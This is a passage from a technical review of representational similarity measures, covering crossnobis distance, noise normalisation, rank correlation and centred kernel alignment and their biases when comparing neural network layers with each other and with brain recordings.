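Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier for separating two groups of patterns, weights the units by w = (x₁ − y₁) Σ⁻¹, where x₁ and y₁ are the two groups' average patterns in the training data. Multiplying w by the difference between the groups in new data gives one term of the crossnobis formula. Crossnobis therefore measures how far apart a discriminant trained on one part of the data places the same two conditions in another part, so it is also called the linear discriminant contrast. Dividing it by its standard error gives the linear discriminant t value, which Nili, Walther and colleagues (2020) use in *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* to test whether a brain region distinguishes similar stimuli.

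If the noise is normally distributed with the same covariance for both conditions, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of Φ(d/2), where d is the true Mahalanobis distance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Distances of 2, 4 and 6 give accuracies of 84%, 97.7% and 99.9%. Accuracy can barely rise beyond that, but the distance can keep growing. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* used crossnobis partly because a classifier already distinguished the brain patterns for different fingers almost perfectly.

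Researchers sometimes remove the noise bias more simply, by subtracting the average distance between repetitions of the same condition from the distance between different conditions. Nili and colleagues found that the resulting index is also affected by differences in variability between conditions. If two conditions have identical true patterns over 100 units and noise variances of 1 and 9, the Euclidean distance between repetitions is about 14.1 for the quieter condition and 42.4 for the noisier one, an average of 28.3. The distance between the two conditions is about 31.6, so the index is about 3.3, whereas crossnobis would average zero.

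### The evidence on reliability

A measure can be unbiased on average and still be unreliable in a single experiment. To test reliability, researchers compute an RDM from each half of a person's data and correlate the two matrices.

*Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* compared measures in this way in simulations and four fMRI datasets. Continuous distances were substantially more reliable than classification accuracy. Accuracy records only whether each test is right or wrong, and it is less reliable when all the patterns shift together between runs. Noise normalisation (dividing by the noise covariance, as in step 4) improved every measure. These results are the main basis for recommending crossnobis over correlation distance.

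Guggenmos, Sterzer and Cichy (2018), in *Multivariate pattern analysis for MEG*, ran a similar comparison with magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields outside the head. Sixteen people saw 92 pictures in two sessions, and the team correlated the RDMs between sessions. Noise normalisation raised this correlation by 0.07 on average across measures, and it usually mattered more than the choice of measure. It also raised classification accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points. Most of the gain came from scaling each sensor separately, but including the covariance between sensors also helped. Estimating the covariance only from the time before each picture appeared made the matrices less reliable, probably because the noise changed once the picture was on screen.

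Cross-validation lowered reliability, measured as the correlation between sessions, by 0.005 for Euclidean distance, which could be chance, and by 0.059 for correlation distance. A cross-validated correlation also has estimated variances in its denominator, which can be close to zero or negative, so Guggenmos and colleagues had to impose limits on it.

Ordinary correlation distance was the most reliable measure by this test, scoring 0.057 higher than ordinary Euclidean distance. The lead disappeared when the team subtracted the mean pattern, which suggests that it came from activity common to all pictures. A measure can therefore be highly repeatable because it consistently reflects something irrelevant to the differences between inputs.

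The case for cross-validation in this study is that the cross-validated distance fell as classifiers became steadily less accurate at telling the pictures apart. The ordinary Euclidean distance instead remained high from about 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared. A researcher who relied on it might have concluded that the brain kept the pictures equally distinct for much longer than it did.

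In *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization*, Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2021) dispute the general recommendation to normalise by noise. They tested correlation distance, classification accuracy, and cross-validated Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances on three fMRI datasets.

| Stimuli and brain region | People | Runs | Effect of noise normalisation on split-half reliability |
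|---|---|---|---|
| 16 striped gratings, primary visual cortex | 10 | 12 | Improved all four measures |
| 54 photographs of objects, object-selective cortex | 14 | 14 or 16 | Improved the two cross-validated distances only |
| 75 videos of touch, temporoparietal junction | 21 | 6 | Lower overall; significant on its own only for correlation distance |

For the touch videos, normalisation also reduced the agreement between people on all four measures. The small number of runs is unlikely to be the reason, because normalisation still helped the cross-validated distances with only six runs of the grating data. Scaling each voxel separately had no significant effect on the touch data, so the harm seems to come from the estimated covariances between voxels. With the six runs of grating data, plain correlation distance without normalisation was more reliable than any of the cross-validated measures.

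Ritchie and colleagues also point out that "Mahalanobis" can refer to different covariance matrices. The procedure above uses the residuals of the recording over time. Their Mahalanobis measure uses the scatter of each condition's patterns across runs, which they call within-class scatter. A researcher can apply either matrix without the other.

Their results weaken the case for routine whitening but not the case for cross-validation, since the product of independent measurements is unbiased with or without whitening. Schütt and colleagues are more positive about whitening. In recordings from the mouse visual cortex, scaling each neuron by its noise made it clearly easier to tell which brain area the data came from, and using the full covariance helped slightly more. They found that whitening never made models harder to tell apart. They used a different criterion, though, so both sets of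 results could be right.

Schütt and colleagues also tested crossnobis on deep-network activations. They took the activations of one layer of AlexNet, averaged them locally to imitate voxels, and added noise with realistic correlations over space and time. They then computed crossnobis matrices and asked which of 12 processing steps in the network had generated the data. Across the simulations, another layer significantly outperformed the true one in only 1.5% of cases, and in 0.3% with their corrected test for generalising to new people and new images at once.

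These simulations show that crossnobis can recover the right layer from noisy data, but they did not compare it with correlation distance or uncorrected distances. In another part of the study, analyses that did not account for how voxels average neighbouring units systematically identified the wrong layer. Removing noise bias doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how the recording relates to the units.

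### Noise in a network that repeats itself exactly

All the noise in the AlexNet simulations came from the simulated scanner. Schütt and colleagues calculated Euclidean distances for the candidate layers from noise-free activations. A trained network's activations usually repeat exactly, apart from tiny rounding differences. This holds even when a chatbot's answers vary, because the randomness is in choosing the next token, and the activations for the prompt stay the same.

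Cross-validating across two runs of such a network has no effect. Both runs give the same difference, δ, and the inner product of δ with itself is ‖δ‖², the ordinary squared Euclidean distance. The noise covariance is a matrix of zeros, which has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. Shrinking the covariance towards its diagonal doesn't help, because the diagonal is also zero. If the researcher substitutes the identity matrix, crossnobis reduces to squared Euclidean distance.

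To use the measure meaningfully, a researcher has to introduce some variation and treat it as noise. The true pattern of a condition is then its average pattern over that variation, and Σ is the covariance that the variation produces. The distance measures how far apart the average patterns of two conditions are, relative to how much each condition varies. A different source of variation changes both the average patterns and Σ.

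Cross-validation and whitening also serve separate purposes. Running a network on thousands of variants of an input takes little compute, and with 1,000 variants per condition the bias in the 100-unit example falls from 200 to 0.2. Cross-validation then hardly matters, but whitening still changes the result, because adding variants doesn't reduce the variation among them.

### Dropout samples

Researchers usually apply dropout only during training, but they can leave it on afterwards, which sets random units to zero so that the same image produces a different pattern each time. Mehrer and colleagues did this with their small image classifiers, training ten networks at each of nine dropout rates from 0 to 0.8. They calculated up to ten RDMs per network from separate dropout samples, then averaged each network's RDMs and compared the averages between networks.

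Training with a dropout rate of 0.6 raised the variance shared by the networks' last-layer matrices from 44% to 64.7%. Averaging ten dropout samples at test time raised it only slightly further, to 67.8%. Dropout made images of the same category cluster more tightly around the category averages, which the networks already agreed on. At a rate of 0.8, the networks agreed less even on these averages.

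Averaging ten RDMs is not cross-validation. It reduces the random scatter in each entry but leaves the bias unchanged, because every one of the ten matrices has the same expected inflation. The size of the bias depends on how the researcher draws the samples. Suppose dropout acts directly on the layer, keeps each unit with probability q, and multiplies the survivors by 1/q to preserve the average. If every image gets its own random selection of units, the expected squared distance between patterns x and y is

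‖x − y‖² + [(1 − q) / q] (‖x‖² + ‖y‖²)

At a dropout rate of 0.6, q is 0.4 and the factor in square brackets is 1.5. Two identical patterns, each with a squared length of 100, would then have an expected squared distance of 300 instead of 0. The bias is larger for longer patterns, so the matrix partly reflects differences in pattern length. Multiplying differences from independent samples would remove the bias. If all the images in a sample share one selection of units, the expected squared distance is ‖x − y‖² / q, and the common factor 1/q does not affect an RDM correlation.

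Whitening by dropout noise also reduces the weight of dominant units, much as standardising does, whether or not those units are unreliable in any ordinary sense. In the layer where dropout is applied, the noise variance of a unit is proportional to its squared activation. Averaged over images, dividing by the noise standard deviation is therefore the same as dividing each unit by its root-mean-square activation, up to a common factor. If the network was trained without dropout, the resulting distance reflects its response to a disturbance that was absent from its training.

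### Several examples of each category

A researcher interested in categories can treat each category as a condition and its images as repeated measurements. The true pattern is then the category's average, and Σ describes how its images vary around that average. In this case, crossnobis measures linear separability, that is, how well a discriminant trained on some images of cats and trucks separates other images of cats and trucks.

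When comparing category averages, cross-validation is useful even though the network is deterministic, because the images are a random sample. With n images per category, p units and an exactly known covariance, the ordinary squared Mahalanobis distance between two category averages is too large by 2p/n on average. For a layer of 2,048 units and 100 images per category, this bias is 41. A true squared distance of 16, less than half the bias, is already enough to tell the two categories apart with 97.7% accuracy. Cross-validating with separate images in the two halves removes this bias.

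When a study treats images as noise, its RDM no longer describes single images. Any arrangement within a category, such as tabby cats near tigers, becomes part of the noise. In the networks of Mehrer and colleagues, most of the disagreement between seeds was in this arrangement. Such a study could therefore report that the networks agree closely when they agree only on how categories are arranged, not on the images within them.

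Crossnobis also detects only differences between category averages. Suppose one category produces the patterns (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and another produces (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the true distance is zero, although a nonlinear classifier could separate the categories perfectly. Unequal spreads cause a milder problem, because a single pooled covariance overstates the variability of a compact category and understates that of a diffuse one.

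It is essential that Σ contains only the variation within categories. The previous section's whitening used the total covariance of the activations, which also includes the differences between categories. If D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance between two equally common categories, calculated with the within-category covariance, the total covariance gives

D² / (1 + D²/4)

Let D² be the squared Mahalanobis distance between the means of two equal-sized categories, computed with the within-category covariance. If the total covariance is used instead, the squared distance can never exceed 4. When D² is 4, the total covariance gives 2, and when D² is 100, it gives 3.85. The better a layer separates the two categories, the more the total covariance discounts the direction that separates them. A paper that reports a "Mahalanobis distance" between network activations therefore has to state which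 covariance it used.

### Augmentations, paraphrases and random seeds

To keep single inputs as conditions, a researcher can vary each one in ways that shouldn't matter, for example by cropping or dimming a photograph or paraphrasing a sentence. The distance then measures how distinct two inputs are relative to the effect of those changes. Dimming the cat and truck photographs from the earlier example would make differences in pattern length count as noise. Cropping them would discount directions that encode an object's position, so a researcher who cares about position should not crop.

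The variants must also be independent between the halves of the data. If both halves contain the same ten paraphrases, they share the same errors, and multiplying their estimates restores the bias. Separate paraphrases from one language model may still share errors if the model tends to make the same changes each time.

Dividing the variants by type gives a different and sometimes more useful measure. The amputation study multiplied differences from separate scanning sessions to find which differences between fingers remained stable over time. A researcher could similarly multiply the difference between two sentences in English by the difference between their German translations. The product would be large only if the language model represented the contrast in the same direction in both languages. It could be zero even if the model distinguished the sentences well in each language, so it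 measures consistency across languages rather than distance within one.

Researchers can't directly use networks trained from different random seeds as repetitions in the crossnobis formula, because the units of one network need not correspond to those of another. Suppose two networks with two units each are identical except that their units are in the opposite order. If the difference between two input patterns is (1, −1) in one network, it is (−1, 1) in the other, and the inner product is −2 instead of 2. A researcher could first rotate one network to match the other, using separate inputs to find the rotation, but the distance would then depend on how well the two networks were matched.

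Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks trained from different random seeds like participants in an experiment. Each network gets its own RDM, and the differences between the RDMs show how well a finding about one network is likely to generalize to another trained the same way.

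## Comparing whole matrices: rank correlation and centred kernel alignment

Once each network has an RDM, the researcher has to score how well two RDMs agree, usually by correlating their dissimilarities. The type of correlation determines which differences between the matrices affect the score. It can remove the effect of some choices made when computing the dissimilarities, but not others.

### Order, spacing and ratios

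Diedrichsen and colleagues choose the comparison measure according to what a model predicts. Spearman's rank correlation suits a model that predicts only the order of the dissimilarities. If the model predicts ties, they recommend another rank measure, Kendall's τ_A. Pearson correlation also uses the spacing between dissimilarities, but it subtracts the mean from each list of dissimilarities, so adding a constant to every entry has no effect. The cosine between the two lists skips this subtraction, so it compares ratios and treats a dissimilarity of zero as meaningful.

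Rank correlation gives the same result for Euclidean and squared Euclidean distance, because squaring keeps distances in the same order, but Pearson correlation can give different results. Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of three pairs of photographs as 1, 2 and 3, and a researcher wants to know which of two layers matches the ratings better.

| | Euclidean distances | Pearson, Euclidean | Pearson, squared Euclidean | Spearman, either distance |
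|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Layer 4 | 1, 1.41, 1.73 | 0.997 | 1 | 1 |

Layer 3 scores best with Euclidean distance and layer 4 with squared Euclidean distance. Spearman correlation is unaffected by the squaring, but it does not distinguish the layers at all.

Euclidean and correlation distance rank the pairs of patterns differently, so no type of correlation removes the difference between the two measures. For the four patterns A to D in the opening section, the Pearson correlation between the correlation distances and the Euclidean distances is −0.19. With squared Euclidean distances it is −0.15, and the Spearman correlation is −0.10 in both cases.

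Pearson correlation can also miss a difference in the ratios between distances. Suppose two layers both sort four photographs into the same two categories. The distance within a category is 1 in both layers, but the distance between categories is 2 in the first and 10 in the second. Although the second layer separates the categories far more sharply, the Pearson correlation between the two matrices is exactly 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.96. When Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated data from two models that differed only in this ratio, selecting a model by Pearson correlation gave the right answer no more often than chance.

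The cosine requires distances with a correct zero point, which noisy recordings give only after cross-validation. In another simulation, four conditions had identical true patterns, but the noise of neighbouring conditions correlated at 0.15. Pearson correlation of ordinary distances favoured a model that grouped neighbours in about 77% of runs, while the cosine of cross-validated distances favoured it in 50%. If a network repeats its activations exactly, its distances have a correct zero point without cross-validation.

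### Dissimilarities that share an input

All these correlations treat the entries of an RDM as separate observations, but the dissimilarity between inputs 1 and 2 and the one between inputs 1 and 3 both depend on x₁, the measured response to input 1. If the true patterns are identical and the noise is independent with equal variance, half the variance of each measured difference comes from the noise in x₁. The differences x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₃ therefore correlate at 0.5 in every unit, and the squared distances correlate at 0.5² = 0.25. Dissimilarities with no input in common are uncorrelated.

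Diedrichsen and colleagues collect these correlations in a matrix V, with one row and one column per dissimilarity, and use its inverse to weight the comparison. If d and e are the lists of dissimilarities from the two RDMs, the whitened cosine is

dᵀV⁻¹e / √[(dᵀV⁻¹d)(eᵀV⁻¹e)]

The weights are far from equal. Fifty photographs give 1,225 dissimilarities, and noise makes them vary most in the direction in which they all rise or fall together. The variance there is 50 times that in most other directions. In another 49 directions, which describe some inputs moving away from all the rest and others moving closer, it is 25 times that in the remaining 1,175. The whitened cosine gives less weight to both kinds of change and most weight to those 1,175 directions.

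In simulations based on three fMRI experiments, whitening substantially increased how often the comparison identified the true model, in many cases to nearly the theoretical maximum. In one simulation, the task was to distinguish eight layers of a neural network using responses to 92 pictures. The benefit grew with the number of conditions. Whitened cosines are hard to interpret on their own because most models score close to 1, so Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest comparing each score with that of a null model in which all conditions are equally far apart.

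If a network has no noise, there is no statistical reason to whiten. Deep-learning researchers still apply these weights, usually without intending to, when they use linear CKA. It is identical to the whitened cosine when the distances are ordinary squared Euclidean distances and the assumed noise is independent and equal.

### Linear CKA in three steps

CKA starts from similarities rather than distances. It first takes the inner product of every pair of patterns, which gives the n-by-n linear kernel matrix K = XXᵀ, with entries Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ.

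The second step centres the rows and columns. Let H = I − 11ᵀ/n, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. Multiplying K by H on both sides subtracts each entry's row mean and column mean and adds back the mean of the whole matrix. The result is the matrix of inner products after subtracting the mean pattern m:

(HKH)ᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − m) · (xⱼ − m)

The third step does the same for the other layer, with L = YYᵀ, and takes the cosine between the two centred matrices as if each were one long list of numbers:

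CKA = Σᵢⱼ (HKH)ᵢⱼ (HLH)ᵢⱼ / (‖HKH‖ ‖HLH‖)

where ‖HKH‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

For a small example, let layer P have one unit, whose activations for three photographs are 2, 0 and 1, and let layer Q have one unit with activations 3, 3 and 0. Subtracting the means gives (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2), and the centred matrices are

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
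| P, photo 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| P, photo 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| P, photo 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, photo 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Q, photo 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Q, photo 3 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the CKA is 0. P separates the first two photographs, and Q separates both of them from the third.

### The same score from squared distances

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that we can reach the same score from an RDM. Let D be the matrix of squared Euclidean distances. Expanding the square gives

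Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

The first term is the same all along row i, and the second is the same all down column j, so centring removes both. This leaves HDH = −2HKH, or

−½HDH = HKH

The factor of −½ applies to both layers, so it cancels in the cosine. Linear CKA is therefore a form of RSA that always uses squared Euclidean distance and compares RDMs by centring the rows and columns of each and then taking the cosine.

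The same distances can give very different scores depending on how the matrices are compared. In the example, the squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in layer P and 0, 9 and 9 in layer Q. Their Pearson correlation is −1, their cosine is 1/3 and their CKA is 0. Williams points out that the uncentred cosine cannot fall below 1/3 for three points in a plane, so a researcher who expects unrelated layers to score near zero would misread a cosine of 1/3. The Pearson correlation of −1 is just as easy to misread, because with three inputs it reflects only that the pair farthest apart in P is the closest in Q.

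Pearson correlation subtracts the same number from every dissimilarity, while CKA subtracts a different amount from each row and column. If one input is far from all the others, CKA keeps that information on the diagonal of the centred matrix, which holds each input's squared distance from the mean pattern. In an ordinary RDM, the diagonal is all zeros.

CKA's comparison can also be applied to other distances. With correlation distance, it gives the linear CKA of patterns normalised to have a mean of 0 across units and a length of 1. With unsquared Euclidean distance, it gives distance correlation. Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, treat distance correlation and CKA as members of one family of centred comparisons that are unaffected by scale.

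Because CKA is a cosine, 1 − CKA can violate the triangle inequality, so it isn't a true distance between layers. Suppose P and R each have one unit, the two units are uncorrelated with equal variance, and Q contains both. CKA is 0.71 between P and Q and between Q and R, but 0 between P and R. 1 − CKA is therefore 1 between P and R, while its values from P to Q and from Q to R add up to only 0.58. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, warn that such violations complicate clustering, since two layers can both be close to a third and far from each other. The angle whose cosine is the CKA does satisfy the triangle inequality. In the example, it is 45 degrees from P to Q, 45 from Q to R and 90 from P to R.

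### Squared variances

Linear CKA gives dominant dimensions even more weight than a Euclidean distance does. A principal component's share of the expected squared distance is proportional to its variance λₖ, but its share of ‖HKH‖² is proportional to λₖ². In the 100-unit layer described earlier, the unit with variance 99 accounts for half the expected squared distance but 99² / (99² + 99) = 99% of ‖HKH‖².

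With many inputs, two such layers have a CKA of 0.99 if they share only the dominant unit and their other 99 units are unrelated. If they share the other 99 units but their dominant units are unrelated, their CKA is 0.01. Standardising every unit first swaps the two values.

| What the layers share | Linear CKA | Linear CKA, standardised units | Normalised Bures similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit of variance 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
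| The 99 units of variance 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The last column shows that the squaring comes from how CKA compares matrices, since normalised Bures similarity starts from the same centred kernel matrices but uses the variances unsquared. Each half of the variance therefore contributes half of the Bures score. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, prove that this score equals the cosine between two layers' centred activations after rotating one layer to match the other as closely as possible. They find only a loose relationship between this measure and CKA and do not expect the two to be interchangeable.

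### The original case for CKA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA to deep learning as a replacement for methods based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds directions in two layers along which the activations correlate, regardless of how much variance those directions have, so its score stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of a layer. Kornblith and colleagues proved that every measure with this property gives the same result for all layers with at least as many units as inputs, if the patterns are linearly independent. Whitening fifty photographs in 49 directions failed for the same reason.

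They argued that variance is worth keeping because networks trained from different seeds had similar large principal components, and because gradient descent learns fastest along directions of high variance.

Their main test used ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the one at the same depth.

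| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Numerator of linear CKA alone | 22.2% |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6% |

The third row shows how much dividing by the norms affects the score. Without that division, a layer with large activations can get a high score with every other layer.

CKA also helped find redundant layers. In a network eight times as deep as the original, more than half the layers were very similar to the last one according to CKA. Classifiers trained on each layer's activations confirmed this: their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

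The layer-matching test is less decisive than it seems from the 99.3% result. It requires only that the right layer score higher than the others, so a measure can pass while exaggerating or understating every similarity. The test also did not include RSA with correlation distance or rank correlation. In transformers, all the measures tested did reasonably well, and CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

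Giving so much weight to variance can also hide the loss of information that a classifier needs. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, removed low-variance principal components from layers and found that CKA changed little, even when a classifier trained on the layer became much less accurate.

### Gaussian kernels and near neighbours

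CKA can use other similarities in place of the inner product. The most common alternative is the Gaussian kernel, also called the RBF kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The RBF kernel equals 1 for identical patterns and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Kornblith and colleagues chose σ as a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that rescaling the whole layer has no effect. The table gives the similarity of two patterns at half the median distance, at the median and at twice the median.

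| σ as a fraction of the median | Half the median | Median | Twice the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.000004 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.000004 | 0 |

At a bandwidth of 1, the kernel values for the three pairs differ clearly. At 0.2, the median and distant pairs become equally dissimilar, and only much closer neighbours affect the score.

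This version of CKA is also a form of RSA. Since k(x, x) = 1, the corresponding dissimilarity is 2 − 2k(x, y), which grows with Euclidean distance but levels off at 2. Williams connects it to topological RSA, which similarly flattens large distances to emphasise which inputs are neighbours.

When the bandwidth σ is very large, the Gaussian kernel is approximately 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2σ². Centring removes the 1 and leaves a multiple of the centred squared distances, so the score approaches linear CKA. When the bandwidth is very small, each input is similar only to itself. Both kernel matrices then approach the identity matrix, and the CKA of any two layers approaches 1. A high score from a narrow kernel can therefore mean that no two inputs counted as similar in either layer.

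In the layer-matching test, Gaussian kernels with bandwidths of 0.4 and 0.8 did as well as linear CKA, finding 99.1% and 99.3% of the corresponding layers, but a bandwidth of 0.2 found only 80.6%. The similar results from linear and moderately wide Gaussian kernels help to explain why most researchers use the linear one. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA and a bandwidth of 0.4 gave strongly correlated results, so it used 0.2 to measure local similarity.

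### Moving a few inputs far away

*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared a layer with a copy in which some inputs' patterns had all been shifted by the same vector. As the shift grows, the distance between the shifted and unshifted patterns becomes much larger than all other distances in the copy. The copy's centred matrix comes to encode only which inputs were shifted, so CKA measures how well the original layer matches that division into two groups.

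If a share ρ of the inputs stays in place, the linear CKA approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × (‖x̄_S‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √R

Here x̄_S is the average pattern of the remaining inputs, with all patterns measured from the original mean pattern. R is the participation ratio, (Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ², which estimates how many dimensions the layer effectively uses. R equals 100 for 100 units of equal variance but 3.96 for the layer with the dominant unit.

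The same formula applies to a single outlier, because moving one input away from the rest is equivalent to moving the rest away from it. In the 100-unit layer, moving one typical input out of 1,000 far enough lowers the CKA to about 0.002, although the other 999 patterns are unchanged.

Davari and colleagues then tested smaller movements. They drew 10,000 random points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away in a random direction. Linear CKA and Gaussian CKA with bandwidths of 0.5 and 1 soon fell below 0.2, although the distances within each cube stayed the same. Gaussian CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 was unaffected because, at that bandwidth, it does not depend on the distances between the cubes.

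In the last hidden layer of a trained CIFAR-10 network, moving one whole class without crossing the boundaries between classes reduced CKA between the original and altered patterns to nearly 0. A single linear classifier could still classify both sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one of the 10,000 images had a similar effect, but only when it was moved much farther.

Some of this may not count as failure. Moving a class far away changes the Euclidean geometry, and a measure of that geometry should reflect the change. The case for calling it a failure is stronger if the next layer has no weights in the direction of the movement, because the network then behaves exactly as before. A single outlier is a clearer problem, and using a rank correlation reduces it. With 1,000 inputs, one outlier affects 999 of the 499,500 dissimilarities, or 0.2%. Those entries can dominate a cosine or a Pearson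 correlation, but in a rank correlation they can only take the highest ranks. Rank correlation helps much less when a whole class moves, because far more of the entries change.

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce chosen CKA values. They started with a network that was 85.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 and trained it further to preserve its outputs and match a target map of the CKA between every pair of layers.

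| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Raise it between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| Raise it between all layers | 85.5% |
| Lower it between all layers | 85.4% |

They could even make the maps resemble pictures, including a Christmas tree and a sword, with accuracies of 85.3% to 85.7%. Gaussian CKA with a bandwidth of 0.8 was almost as easy to manipulate, although lowering the CKA values between all layers reduced accuracy to 84.3%.

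Nothing in the training specified how to change the CKA. In the network with high CKA between all layers, training had moved part of one class far from the other images in the last hidden layer. If the same few images are outliers in two layers, both centred matrices mainly reflect those images, and the CKA approaches 1.

These networks show that CKA can change almost independently of accuracy, but not that it often does in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that such movements may never occur in many applications, but they cite one case that arose without manipulation. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues found that many layers of very wide or deep networks had high CKA with one another. A year later they traced the high values to a few dominant images. A researcher can check for this by recomputing CKA without the inputs farthest from the mean pattern.

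### Unrelated layers that score close to 1

CKA can also be high because there are too few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two layers of unrelated random activations. For n inputs and layers of p₁ and p₂ units, it can be written as

CKA ≈ 1 / √[(1 + (n + 1)/p₁)(1 + (n + 1)/p₂)]

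For layers of 512 and 2,048 units, this gives 0.94 with 50 inputs, 0.48 with 1,000 and 0.09 with 10,000. So a score of 0.94 for 50 photographs would not be evidence that the layers have anything in common.

The diagonal of the kernel matrix causes this bias. When random patterns have many units, each has a much larger inner product with itself than with any other pattern. Both kernel matrices are then close to multiples of the identity matrix, so their cosine is close to 1. This also means that all the inputs are nearly the same distance apart in both layers. The Pearson correlation between the two RDMs doesn't have this bias, because it subtracts that common distance.

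The approximation assumes independent units with equal variance. More generally, the participation ratio replaces the number of units, so the bias is smaller in layers with dominant dimensions. With fifty inputs, two unrelated layers of 100 equally variable units score about 0.66. If each layer instead has one unit with variance 99 and 99 units with variance 1, they score about 0.07.

Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the consequences with brain recordings of people looking at pictures of objects. They compared fMRI responses to 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG) responses to 1,854 images with the layers of two image networks. As a control, they shuffled the brain responses so that they no longer matched the images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly lower for the shuffled fMRI data than for the real data, and it was the same for the shuffled and real MEG data. In both cases, CKA rose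 through the layers of the networks. Without the control, a researcher might have mistaken this rise for a finding about the brain.

The correction avoids comparing any input with itself. Let K̃ and L̃ be the uncentred kernel matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the sums of their rows. A formula by Song and colleagues replaces the numerator of CKA with

[ Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (Σᵢ aᵢ)(Σᵢ bᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2 / (n − 2)) Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ ] / (n(n − 3))

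The second and third terms do the centring without using the same input twice. The researcher applies the formula to the two layers for the numerator and to each layer paired with itself for the denominator. Cross-validated distances rely on the same idea. The corrected score can also be negative. In Murphy and colleagues' experiments, the score was zero for random and shuffled data, slightly positive for the real fMRI data, and zero for the real MEG data, so the apparent match between the networks and the MEG recordings had come entirely from the bias.

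The correction is sufficient for comparing fully recorded layers on a sample of inputs, although a small bias remains because the score is a ratio. Brain recordings also sample the neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the corrected numerator is then still unbiased, but the denominator is too large on average because it compares each sampled neuron with itself. This lowers the score. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, also found that CKA underestimates similarity when few neurons are recorded. In a comparison between a network and a brain, sampling the inputs can therefore raise the score while sampling the neurons lowers it.

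Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased. They propose dividing each centred kernel matrix by its layer's number of units, then measuring the squared distance between the two matrices instead of their cosine. This distance has an unbiased estimator, which leaves out every comparison of an input or a neuron with itself. The estimator's precision depends on the numbers of inputs and neurons but not on how many dimensions the inputs have, so it remains practical for natural images. Unlike CKA, the distance changes when all the activations in one layer double, so the researcher has to put the two layers on a common scale first.

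## Cases where the measure changed the conclusion, and cases where it did not

Changing the dissimilarity measure almost always changes the scores, but it doesn't always change the conclusion. Suppose a researcher asks which of two hypotheses, or which of two networks, better matches a dissimilarity matrix, and let g be the difference between their scores. If g is clearly positive under one measure and clearly negative under another, the conclusion has reversed. If g is distinguishable from zero under only one measure, the result has gained or lost statistical significance. If g keeps its sign and remains distinguishable from zero, only the size of the effect has changed.

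A loss of significance can mean very little, because g may have fallen only slightly, from just above the threshold to just below it. To show that two measures disagree, a researcher needs to know how uncertain the change in g is.

### Left and right profiles in the face area

In macaques, neurons in one face-responsive region prefer a single view of the head, such as the left profile. Neurons in a region at a later stage of processing respond similarly to mirror-image views, such as the left and right profiles. Freiwald and Tsao reported this in 2010 and proposed that mirror symmetry is a step towards recognising a face from any angle. Neuroscientists have since disagreed about which of these regions the human fusiform face area resembles.

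Ramírez, Cichy and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Code for Face Orientation in the Human Fusiform Face Area*, scanned people who looked at the centre of a screen while faces turned to one of five angles between −90 and 90 degrees appeared above or below it. They compared the face area's RDM with two hypothetical RDMs, one for single-view tuning and one for mirror-symmetric tuning. Under single-view tuning, dissimilarity grows with the angle between two heads, so the left and right profiles are the most dissimilar pair. These profiles are nearly the same under mirror-symmetric tuning.

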